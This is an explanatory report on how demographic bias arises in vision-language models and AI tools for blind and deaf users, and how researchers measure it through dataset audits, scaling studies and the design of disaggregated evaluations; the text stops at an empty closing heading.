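# Demographic bias in vision-language models and assistive technologies: how disparities arise and how they are measured

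## What the tools do and who can be served worse

Demographic bias in assistive technology means that a tool works better for some groups of people than for others, or describes some groups more accurately. An assistive tool helps a disabled person do something their disability makes hard. Some apps and glasses describe photographs aloud to blind people, and captioning software turns speech into text for deaf people. Most of the newer image tools run on vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can match a picture to text, describe it or answer questions about it.

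A difference between groups, called a disparity or gap, can come from a model's data, its design or the conditions in which people use it. Averages hide such gaps. An app that answers 90% of all questions correctly may answer only 50% of questions correctly for a group that makes up a tenth of its users, if it answers about 94% correctly for everyone else.

### The tools in use

Blind people who wanted a picture described used to need another person. Services such as Be My Eyes and Aira still connect them to sighted assistants by live video. Microsoft's Seeing AI was among the first apps to describe pictures with software, at first by captioning each photograph. Seeing AI and Be My AI, the automated service inside Be My Eyes, now also let users ask questions. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) built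 an app that follows the same pattern. The user takes a photograph, hears a short description and then asks for missing details, such as the dose on a medicine label.

Google has added similar functions to Android. According to Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*, its Gemini models describe images in TalkBack, the Android screen reader, even where a web page supplies no description. On Pixel phones, according to the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), Gemini gives richer scene descriptions in the camera's Guided Frame feature, which used to report little more than the number of faces in view. The newest addition, Guided Vision, arrived in October 2026 and describes the surroundings in real time. Aiming a camera is a real obstacle for someone who cannot see the screen, and Guided Vision gives spoken instructions to pan right, tilt down or step back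 when the camera needs a better view, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*.

Smart glasses with a camera, speakers and an AI assistant in the frame let the wearer ask about a sign or a package without taking out a phone, which leaves the hands free. In August 2026, Meta offered the charity Vision Ireland 15,000 pairs of its Ray-Ban glasses, enough for every blind or visually impaired adult the charity supports (Ben, 2026, *15.000 Smart Glasses für Blinde und Sehbehinderte*).

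Navigation is a harder task for these tools because the user is moving. CBS News' *NYU Langone researchers build AI-powered tools to improve accessibility for blind people* covers apps for grocery shopping and the New York subway. Ordinary scene descriptions are poor guidance for navigation. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, gave six blind and low-vision people model-written guidance. The participants wanted a short overview followed by directions and distances in metres or steps, and found general warnings to watch out for cars of little use. Google warns people not to use Guided Vision for navigation or obstacle detection, or in place of a cane, according to the Ukrainian news item *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026).

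Automatic captions use speech recognition, a related technology that works from sound. They appear on recorded videos, in online meetings and, on a phone, during face-to-face conversations.

The best recent figures on how many people rely on these tools come from a 2025 AFB survey of 1,735 people in the United States, 1,070 of them disabled. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) reports that 79% of the blind and low-vision participants used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud, and that 51% of those users did so at least once a day. Of the same users, 93% had AI read text, and about three quarters also used it to describe photographs and scenes or to identify details such as what a can holds. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, 61% used AI captions, and more than half of these 54 users did so daily. These percentages do not describe disabled people at large,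 because AFB sampled disabled adults who already used AI at least occasionally.

### Two kinds of vision-language model

A contrastive model scores how well an image and a piece of text match. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar things close together. Training uses large batches of pairs, and each step adjusts both networks to move every image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

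The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings **u** and **v** it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a blind user photographs a white cane leaning against a door, and the app must choose among three labels. The sharp photograph has the embedding (3, 4), and the label "a white cane" has (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A blurred photograph of the same cane has a different embedding, (1.4, 4.8).

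| Label | Label's embedding | Similarity to sharp photo | Similarity to blurred photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a white cane" | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| "an umbrella" | (0, 5) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| "a broom" | (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The model picks the label with the highest score, so it labels the sharp photograph a cane and the blurred one an umbrella. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because nobody had to supply example pictures of canes first. The method has no built-in "none of these" option, and it can turn similar scores into very different probabilities. CLIP multiplies its similarities by about 100 before converting them into probabilities, so with two labels, scores of 0.27 and 0.25 become 88% and 12%.

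A generative model writes its answer in words. An image encoder, often the image half of a contrastive model like CLIP, divides the picture into small squares and computes an embedding for each. A connecting network converts these embeddings into the form a language model uses to represent words. The language model then produces the answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the image, the user's question and the text so far. Be My AI and Gemini's camera features use generative models.

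A vision-language model's answers need not come from a fixed list, so it can read a label, compare two shirts or decline to answer. But its language model has learned which words usually follow others, and when the image provides little evidence, the answer can come from those patterns instead. This may be why an app, given an image of one AFB participant's tube of skin medication, produced an instruction to chew four tablets twice a day.

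Contrastive models remain useful where speed matters. Kim and colleagues considered both contrastive and generative models as automatic graders of navigation advice. They judged that CLIP-based scorers are fast but handle long instructions poorly, while generative models can handle the text but need much more time and computing power. A generative model that uses a contrastive model's encoder can inherit that encoder's weaknesses, and CLIP is less accurate on photographs taken by blind people than on typical web images.

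### Right once and right every time

Current models are very good at answering simple questions about pictures and text, but they are still not quite dependable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) separates those two qualities. Its 544 questions are elementary, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in families of four close variants, and each family is built from a seed question that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly in an earlier trial.

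On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then counted a success only when a model was right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. By this stricter count, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest scored 80.5%. Some of the fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter count is more relevant to someone who asks an app about every tin in the cupboard. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with these errors than it did on text.

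Models score lower on *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a harder test made up of 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly on their own. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them in at least one of three tries, and only 27.5% of the counting questions. These results don't reflect everyday error rates, because Su and colleagues had removed the questions that models already solved reliably.

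Neither test was made for blind users, which matters more than the difference between the two scores. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University reviewed the usual tests and found that they mostly used clear pictures by sighted photographers and short questions, often in English. The researchers asked visually impaired people what they needed and tried 13 freely available models on those tasks. In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Hildebrandt (2026) reports that most models struggled to read Braille from a photograph. The models also recognised everyday objects more easily than the equipment many blind people depend on, and were less consistent in languages other than English.

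Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used the researchers' app at home and elsewhere. The app's first description of a photograph contained no invented detail in 91.8% of cases. It did worse on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer another 10.8%. The app ran on GPT-4o in late 2024, and today's models would probably do better. The drop in performance from overview to detail still matters, because the detail is often what the user wanted.

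### How a group can lose

There are two people to keep in mind. The user operates the tool, and the depicted person appears in the image.

A tool serves a user worse when it recognises that user's photographs or surroundings less well. One AFB participant complained that an app sometimes failed to read packages from discount stores such as Aldi. If that holds generally, people who shop there get less out of the app than people who buy national brands. Researchers call this kind of difference between groups a quality-of-service harm. One complaint does not establish a gap, and testing for one would require photographing comparable discount-store and national-brand products and counting how often the app fails on each.

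A wrong description can harm the person it depicts. For example, a blind patient might ask an app about a photograph of a clinic's staff, and the app might label a woman in a white coat a nurse and the man beside her a doctor, when both are doctors. The patient would come away with a false belief, and the woman would have suffered a representational harm, perhaps without ever finding out. A tool does this kind of harm when it describes a group in a stereotyped, demeaning or false way. Captions can also wrong a speaker. In one case, software attributed a racial slur to an AFB participant's coworker who had not said it. Descriptions could also be stereotyped as a set even if each one is accurate, for instance if an app regularly mentions women's looks and men's jobs.

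A tool can also withhold information, such as the name on a letter, which a sighted person could read on the envelope. In the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app declined to identify names or addresses for some participants, while for others it read out salary figures and the full names on medical labels. The study had twenty participants, too few to show whether refusals differed by demographic group. Developers may have good privacy reasons for such limits, but a limit that affects one group's questions more often is still a quality-of-service harm. Long answers can also obscure information. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand blind users* (Mirchandani, 2026) describes a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave lengthy replies instead of the specific detail a blind user had asked for.

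In *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of face analysis, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' gender classifiers on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The audit helped establish the practice of comparing error rates by group, now known as disaggregated evaluation.

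### Why a blind user is more exposed

The same mistake can harm a blind user more than a sighted one. A sighted person who hears a wrong description can glance at the picture. A blind person has to notice that something is off, and then check by touch or smell, take another photograph or find someone who can see. In the AFB survey, 21% of blind and low-vision users said that an error in a description had hurt them, against 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that this is because blind users often cannot confirm the descriptions, and because some use the tool for riskier tasks, such as reading medical and financial papers. Frequency of use probably contributes too, since only 9% of sighted users used these descriptions daily, so blind users received more of them and presumably more wrong ones. The survey does not separate these causes.

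Plausible errors are the most dangerous because users are less likely to notice them. An instruction to chew an ointment is obviously wrong, but Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also found wrong addresses, wrong cooking times and doses of 100 mg in place of 200 mg. The tone of an answer doesn't help users spot such errors either. According to Anders Søgaard, one of the lead researchers on the Copenhagen study, models repeatedly gave their most confident answers to the hardest questions, even when the image held too little information.

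User satisfaction is also a poor way to detect errors, because users don't lower their ratings for errors they don't notice. Participants in the diary study rated the app 4.13 out of 5 on average. Low ratings typically came from people who already had some idea of the right answer or found out soon afterwards, such as a traveller who got confused while boarding a plane because the app had misread a seat number. A group could therefore get worse answers than everyone else and still report being happy with the tool.

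## How training data and pretraining produce differences between groups

Developers build a vision-language model in stages, and a gap between groups can arise at any stage. They collect images and captions from the web, discard pairs that seem mismatched, and use the rest for pretraining, the long first round of training that gives a model its general abilities. For a generative model, they also attach a language model already trained on text alone, then train the combined system to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Researchers understand the early stages much better than the late ones. A few large image-caption datasets are public, but companies rarely release the version of a model from before its safety training.

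### Who appears in the images

Most captions in these datasets are alt-text, the descriptions that website owners attach to images for screen readers to read aloud. Today's image-description models therefore learned largely from text meant for blind people, and much of that text is poor. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text and 10.9% of those with alt-text had an uninformative description, such as the word "blank". Many owners write alt-text mainly to attract search engines. Captions also rarely mention disability equipment such as white canes.

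The fullest count of who appears in such data covers LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs drawn from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label every visible person in the 375.7 million pairs whose images were still online.

The researchers first ran a detector to draw a box around each person, which produced 276.8 million boxes. One annotator checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were fully correct. In 10%, the detector had drawn a box around something that was not a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone. The researchers then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably agree with human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

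To label gender, they had three vision-language models sort a sample of 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. They kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole dataset. They labelled race in much the same way, with seven categories plus "unclear", but first searched the captions for countries and other words linked to each category so that the training sample would contain enough people from the rarer groups.

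The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out boxes and the race classifier 87.4%. These figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy because the held-out boxes came from the same pool of easy cases on which the three models had agreed. A check by two people on 648 images is more informative. For race, the agreement between the classifier and a person, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.638. The two people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. The classifier is therefore about as good as a human onlooker at labeling race, but onlookers often disagree. All these labels describe how someone looks to others, and they leave out non-binary people.

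About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear. About 28% showed people perceived as White, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. Southeast Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern people each appeared in a small fraction. More than half of the boxes had no usable sign of race, so over half of the remaining boxes showed White people.

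Girrbach and colleagues also looked at which people appear alongside which words. They took 63 words about crime, expanded from a list in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), and collected every image whose caption contained one. They discarded images with unclear or mixed labels and compared each group's share of the remainder with its usual share of the dataset:

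Δ = (share among crime-word images − usual share) / usual share

A Δ of 1 means the group's share doubled, and −0.5 means it halved. Men's share rose by 57% (Δ = 0.57). If men normally make up 55% of the people labelled male or female, as the figures of 42 and 35 above imply, that increase would bring their share to about 86%.

| Perceived group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
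| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The Middle Eastern share roughly tripled from a small base, so the fall in the White share involves more images. The figures also don't measure how often captions call someone a criminal, because an image with a crime word in its caption may show a victim, a judge or an actor. That distinction may make little difference to a model that learns from which words accompany which images.

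The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of any racial group, at 40%.

They also had a vision-language model describe each boxed person, then searched the descriptions for themes that appeared with a group more often than expected by chance. Middle Eastern men were associated with firearms and the military, Southeast Asian women with markets and fruit and vegetables, and White women with pregnancy and flowers. These associations are weaker evidence about the web because the descriptions may include the model's own stereotypes.

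### What filtering removes

LAION-400M's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the images and captions they collected from the web. They computed the cosine similarity between each image and its caption and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3. This method, called CLIP-score filtering, is common because it improves accuracy on standard tests, but later models then tend to learn from data that lacks whatever CLIP matches poorly.

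To measure whose images the filter removes, Hong and colleagues applied it to 12.8 million unfiltered pairs from DataComp, a research project on building datasets, and kept the top-scoring 30%. They then ran a commercial face classifier on a sample, which gave them about 11,000 images with exactly one face.

Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, although the filter kept images of men only 3.8 percentage points more often than images of women. In what Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification, that small difference multiplied an existing imbalance. The published figures imply pass rates of about 28.6% for men and 24.8% for women. Starting from 1,421 images of men for every 1,000 of women, those rates leave 406 and 248, a 64% difference.

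Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" also passed less often than captions with other identity words, and images of older women passed less often than images of older men. Websites from non-Western countries generally did worse than Western ones. Nearly half of English captions passed, more than in any other common language, as expected given that CLIP learned from English. Among faces grouped by race, Black faces passed most often, followed by White and then Asian faces, so the filter did not penalise every minority.

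Filtering can change which words are associated with each group, as well as how many examples of each group remain. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned a man, and captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they mentioned a woman.

Hong and colleagues avoid claiming that CLIP rejects images because of who is in them. Some groups may appear more often on websites with good alt-text. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the filter, but the resulting dataset is unbalanced either way.

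They did not train models on the filtered data. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on CLIP-filtered data and found that the filtering made models worse on images from a wider range of cultures, even when they started from 100 billion image-text pairs.

Curating training data may well make vision-language models less dependent on backgrounds, but a comparison in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives little reason to expect that it makes them fairer to people. The study tested 194 contrastive models and recorded worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for whichever group a model handles worst. On a test of recognising cars against different backgrounds, such as a pickup truck in a city, models trained on one carefully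 curated dataset averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for models trained on an uncurated dataset of similar size. The study's only test on people asked for hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond men are usually the worst-served group. On that test, the figures were 78.0% for the curated dataset and 77.7% for the uncurated one.

### From captions to associations

Contrastive training turns these patterns into model behaviour fairly directly, because it pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together. If captions containing "sailor" mostly accompany images of men, then features common to images of men help the model find the right caption, and the embedding of "sailor" moves closer to those of images of men. This happens without any gender labels. Such associations have many chances to form in LAION-400M, where only 17% of images show both men and women.

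Girrbach and colleagues tested how well the counts in the data predict the associations in the model. They used thousands of words for jobs, roles and traits, and kept only those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. The largest set, from a study of image search results, supplied 2,261 of them.

The dataset's bias for a word is the share of images that show women, out of all images that have the word in a caption and show only women or only men.

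They then measured the bias of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. They took a set F of images of women and a set M of images of men, and calculated the cosine similarity between each image and the word c:

d(c) = (mean similarity of c to F − mean similarity of c to M) / standard deviation of the similarities across F and M

A positive d(c) means that the word is closer to images of women than to images of men. For example, if "sailor" has an average similarity of 0.21 to images of women and 0.23 to images of men, and the standard deviation is 0.02, then d is −1. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all words on a common scale, which is necessary because raw similarities differ little from one another.

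Finally, they plotted d(c) against the female share for every word and fitted a straight line. The line accounted for 71% of the variation in d(c) (R² = 0.71) when the images in F and M came from LAION-400M itself, and for 57% and 64% with two other image sets. The fit may have been closer with LAION-400M partly because the model had probably trained on many of those images. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, although the fit was looser for a second word list that contained more general adjectives.

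The researchers repeated the test with two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They made at least 100 images for each word and counted how many showed women. R² was 0.64 and 0.63, even though these models were trained on subsets of a larger LAION dataset.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the data linearly predict 60–70% of gender bias in the models. This figure is an R², which measures how well a linear fit to the data predicts which words lean further towards women or men than others. It does not mean that the data cause 60–70% of the bias, or that balancing the captions would remove that much. R² also doesn't depend on the overall size of the bias, so it would stay the same if a model doubled every association or shifted every word towards men by the same amount.

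The remaining 30–40% is equally hard to interpret. Some of it is probably measurement noise, and some may come from indirect links, where a word rarely appears with women but often appears with other words that do. Fitting curves instead of straight lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points. Establishing cause would require changing the data and retraining a model, as experiments with balanced data do.

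The same test for race was inconclusive because too few images of non-White people appeared with each word to give reliable counts. The groups with the least data are therefore also the hardest to audit.

### Whether more data helps

Many people hope that a larger dataset will reduce these problems. LAION-400M's successor, LAION-2B, has 2 billion English pairs, and the open-source project OpenCLIP offers models of the same design trained on each dataset. Comparing these models does not isolate the effect of dataset size, because LAION's builders also lowered the filter threshold from 0.3 to 0.28, and the training runs may have differed in other ways.

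*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) found a higher rate of hateful text in the larger dataset's captions than in the smaller one's. The rate rose by nearly 12%, according to the Mozilla Foundation, where Birhane was a senior fellow.

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) then tested the models on 597 studio portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. Everyone had a neutral expression and wore the same grey T-shirt. The models had to choose among eight labels for each face: "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table gives the percentage of men that two of the models labelled "criminal".

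| Men | Smaller model, 400M pairs | Smaller model, 2B pairs | Larger model, 400M pairs | Larger model, 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99 | 80 | 12 | 77 |
| Latino | 98 | 51 | 2 | 71 |
| White | 89 | 33 | 8 | 61 |
| Asian | 89 | 10 | 0 | 29 |

Training on more data made the smaller model (ViT-B/32) assign the label less often and the larger one (ViT-L/14) assign it far more often. But the gap between Black and White men widened in both, from 10 to 46 percentage points in the smaller model and from 4 to 16 in the larger. In ViT-B/16, an intermediate design, the gap narrowed slightly, from 26 to 23 points.

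The jump in the larger model is also less of a change than it seems, because the extra data mostly shifted probability from one insulting label to another. For Black men, the average probability of "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points while that of "suspicious person" fell by 65. Seven of the eight labels were insults, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or wording could reverse the results. The experiment shows that more data does not reliably remove this kind of bias, but it doesn't show that more data generally makes it worse.

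*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares the same two datasets using two other sets of photographs, and makes a stronger claim, that every measure of bias worsened with the larger dataset. But of the 24 comparisons it reports, bias rose in 14, including six of the eight that involved crime labels, and fell in 10.

In a comparison of models trained on datasets of equal size, the larger OpenAI CLIP model gave crime labels to one gender 23% more often than to the other on one set of face photographs. For the matching model trained on LAION-400M, the difference was 218%. The average gap between racial groups, however, was smaller in the LAION model, so which model appears less biased depends on whether gender or race is measured.

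Wang and colleagues increased the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs while keeping the amount of computing the same. Accuracy on standard Western-centred tests barely changed. One model's accuracy at identifying where in the world a photograph of a home was taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Accuracy gaps between income groups and between regions also shrank, but the association between gender and occupation did not change.

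The smaller dataset's 10 billion pairs were a random tenth of the larger one's 100 billion, which helps explain this. A rare object that appeared 50 times in the smaller set would appear about 500 times in the larger one, which may be enough for a model to learn it. But if 90% of the images captioned "nurse" showed women in the smaller set, about 90% would in the larger set too. More data of the same kind adds examples of rare things without changing proportions, so it should reduce recognition errors more than stereotypes.

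Even the gains in recognition may be modest for a blind user, who needs to know what an object is more than which country the photograph comes from. When Wang and colleagues tested their largest model on naming household items from homes around the world, its error rate fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%.

Training on larger datasets may even make models reproduce human stereotypes more closely. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared models' biases with the snap judgements people make about character from faces. The more data a model had trained on, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled that of human biases.

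Changing the mix of training data may also reduce disparities. Wang and colleagues raised seven under-represented languages, including Swahili and Telugu, to 1% of the data each, and performance improved on those languages and on culturally diverse images with little loss elsewhere. In the hair-colour test by Sarridis and colleagues, two models trained on the worldwide dataset MetaCLIP 2 scored 83.0% and 86.1% for their worst-served group, while models of the same two sizes trained on an earlier web crawl scored 79.2% and 78.9%. This result is encouraging but rests on only two pairs of models. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested four multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages and did not find the reduction in bias that many people expect from multilingual training.

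The evidence on the effect of model size is weaker than the evidence on dataset size. Sarridis and colleagues made 26 hair-colour comparisons between models that differed only in size, and the larger model did worse for the worst-served group in 16 of them. The average difference was only about half a percentage point.

### What the language model adds

Another source of bias in generative models is the language prior, the word patterns that their language model applies to every photograph.

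A model's prior can decide its answer when the image is unclear, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that, before using the photograph, the model assigns "nurse" four times the probability of "doctor" for a woman in a clinic. A sharp photograph that shows her badge is ten times as likely if she is a doctor as if she is a nurse. The odds become 10 to 4 in favour of "doctor", a probability of 71%. A blurred photograph that shows only a white coat is just twice as likely if she is a doctor. The odds of "doctor" are then 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

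Real models don't multiply odds this neatly, but the example suggests that stereotyped guesses should be more common with blurred or badly framed photos. If so, tests on clear images will underestimate the problem for blind users.

The simplest way to detect the prior is to remove the image. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), models fill in a missing word in a sentence, once with an image and once from the text alone. A wrong answer that stays the same without the image probably came from the text. The paper does not study demographic groups, but researchers can use the same comparison for them.

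In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) compared how six models portrayed men and women. They gave the models 1,440 prompts, each with an image, asking for short profiles of a man and a woman and a story about them. They then repeated the test without images.

Most of the differences kept their direction when the models received only text. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of traits that were warm rather than competent was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for men with images, and 4.8 points higher with text alone. For Phi-4-Multimodal, the difference grew from 7.3 points with images to 10.3 points with text alone. The text was evidently enough to produce a gendered pattern, which the images sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened.

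In Xu and Wang's tests, GPT-4o gave the woman higher status more often than the man, both with the real images and with text alone. With a blank image, it favored the man slightly. An auditor who used a blank image instead of no image to isolate the language prior could therefore get the direction of a bias wrong.

The prompts also named the characters, so the text revealed each character's gender. When a blind user photographs a stranger, any cue about gender normally has to come from the image. The study shows that the language prior exists, but not how much it affects ordinary descriptions.

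### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train a model on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, partly to discourage stereotypes and harmful replies. This could reduce differences between groups, for instance by teaching the model to describe a white coat without guessing the wearer's job. It could also create differences if the model learns to hedge or refuse more often when asked about some groups than others.

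There is very little direct evidence on which of these happens. Xu and Wang found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave men the larger share of warm traits, by 2.9 points, while the other five models all favoured women. They suggest that Gemini may have overcorrected for the usual stereotype, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A test would compare the same model before and after its safety training, using the same images and questions.

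Differences between finished products can at best suggest what causes bias. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares commercial image generators using identical prompts about professions. The systems varied dramatically in how much they exaggerated gender stereotypes. Developers' choices evidently matter a great deal, but the systems presumably differ in data, design and safety training, so the comparison cannot show which choices were responsible.

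## Choosing the groups, the labels and the test images

Auditors of an assistive tool first decide which groups to compare, how to determine who belongs to each, and which images to use. These decisions can hide a gap between groups, exaggerate it or reverse its direction. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) discuss each decision in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. Their main example is face analysis, but most of their advice also applies to apps that describe photographs.

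### Which use and which people

A tester has to begin with a particular use, because the groups to compare depend on it. For reading medicine labels, they are groups of users, who may differ in the language of their packaging or in how steadily they can hold a phone. If the same app also describes strangers, that use has to be tested by comparing groups of the people in the images.

A tester can examine the whole app, which comes closer to what users experience, or only one part of it. Testing one part helps to locate an error but can miss failures in earlier parts of the app. For example, a face-identification system works only on faces that a detector has already found. If the test images contain only those faces, the results leave out everyone the detector missed.

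The design also depends on how firm a conclusion the tester wants. In an exploratory test, the tester looks for possible gaps and can cover many groups loosely. In a confirmatory test, the tester has to state a hypothesis in advance and account for everything else that could affect the score, such as lighting or pose. This is hard enough that Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known evaluations as exploratory.

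Testers often choose race and gender because worse performance for an already disadvantaged group adds to existing injustice. But both are social categories whose boundaries vary by place and period. Observable properties such as hair length avoid some of that difficulty, though someone still has to decide what counts as short. A performance gap between long-haired and short-haired people also doesn't establish a gap between women and men.

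Existing image collections are the easiest source of test data, but they often contain too few people from the groups being compared. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru checked two standard face datasets and found that darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of one and 4.4% of the other. They then built their own test set from portraits of parliamentarians in three African and three Nordic countries. Lighting and pose were fairly constant across these portraits, but age, glasses and facial expression still varied.

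Photographs from a tool's own users reflect real conditions best, but they rarely come with demographic labels and may include only a few people from a small group. Commissioning new photographs gives the tester the most control but costs the most.

A balanced test set also burdens members of disadvantaged groups. It needs proportionally more volunteers from small groups, so they end up doing more of the work of proving that a product fails them. Some would rather nobody ran the test, because others can misuse a record of who belongs to which group. The collection method can also exclude people. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many disabled people were unable to record and upload the speech or video samples that might have improved systems for them. An audit that needs photographs from blind people could easily exclude them in the same way if its upload page doesn't work with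 a screen reader.

### Self-reported and perceived labels

Demographic labels can be self-reported by the person in the photograph or perceived by an onlooker or a classifier. Testing whether a tool misgenders people requires self-reported labels. If a tool refers to a long-haired man as "she" and an annotator, judging by his hair, also labels him a woman, the test will count the tool's error as a correct answer.

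Perceived labels are often better for studying stereotypes, because a model responds to how people look. If an app describes men who look Middle Eastern as threatening, it will also describe some men with no Middle Eastern ancestry that way. Self-reported labels would place those men in another group and understate the effect.

Onlookers disagree about perceived labels, as the two people who checked race labels in the LAION-400M audit often did. Random labelling mistakes make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a tool is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, the groups are the same size, and annotators randomly put 15% of each group in the wrong one. The tool is then right for 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 80 = 88.5% of the people labelled A and 81.5% of those labelled B, so the tester measures a gap of 7 points when the real one is 10. Mistakes that are not random have less predictable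 effects. If annotators misjudge people mainly in dark photographs, where the tool also makes more errors, the measured gap could be larger or smaller than the real one.

Self-reporting is impractical for photographs taken from the web, because testers can't ask the strangers in them how they identify. Testers who assign labels themselves may guess wrong, and they may not have the right to label other people at all.

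### Race or ancestry, gender or pronouns

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a public set of photographs for testing bias, which Sony AI released in November 2025. Its creators recorded ancestry instead of race and pronouns instead of gender (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*).

Racial categories differ between countries, so the same woman might be classified differently in Brazil and the United States. Her ancestry stays the same, which makes it more useful for a worldwide dataset. FHIBE's participants could report ancestry from one or more of 20 subregions in five regions. But ancestry is an imperfect guide to how other people see someone. A result for "Africa" averages over Egyptians and Nigerians, whom a model may treat very differently. An audit of how tools treat people seen as Black needs racial labels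 as well.

Pronouns are less private than gender identity, because most people already share them. They are also close to what a description app produces, so they make it easy to catch an app that calls a woman "he". But they can't show whether an app serves transgender women worse than other women, since most people in both groups use "she". Similarly, a non-binary person who uses "he" is grouped with everyone else who does.

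### Two scales for skin tone

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in 1975 to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It began with four types of white skin, and later versions added two for brown and black skin. The six-type scale can show a gap between light and dark skin, but it groups many dark tones together, so it can't detect differences among them.

The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-tone scale, which Google released in 2022, to cover darker skin in more detail. It can reveal gaps that the Fitzpatrick scale misses. However, using more tones makes each group smaller, and annotators may struggle to tell neighbouring tones apart, particularly in a badly lit photograph. Lighting is a problem for either scale when annotators work from pictures, because the same face looks darker in shadow.

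Both scales describe skin, and neither reliably substitutes for race or ancestry. When Xiang and colleagues tested older, specialised vision models on FHIBE, groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry showed much larger disparities than groups defined by only one of them. Some of that increase may arise because the combined groups are smaller, and scores for small groups vary more by chance. The result still suggests that an audit with only skin-tone labels would miss differences between people with similar skin tones.

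### How Sony built FHIBE

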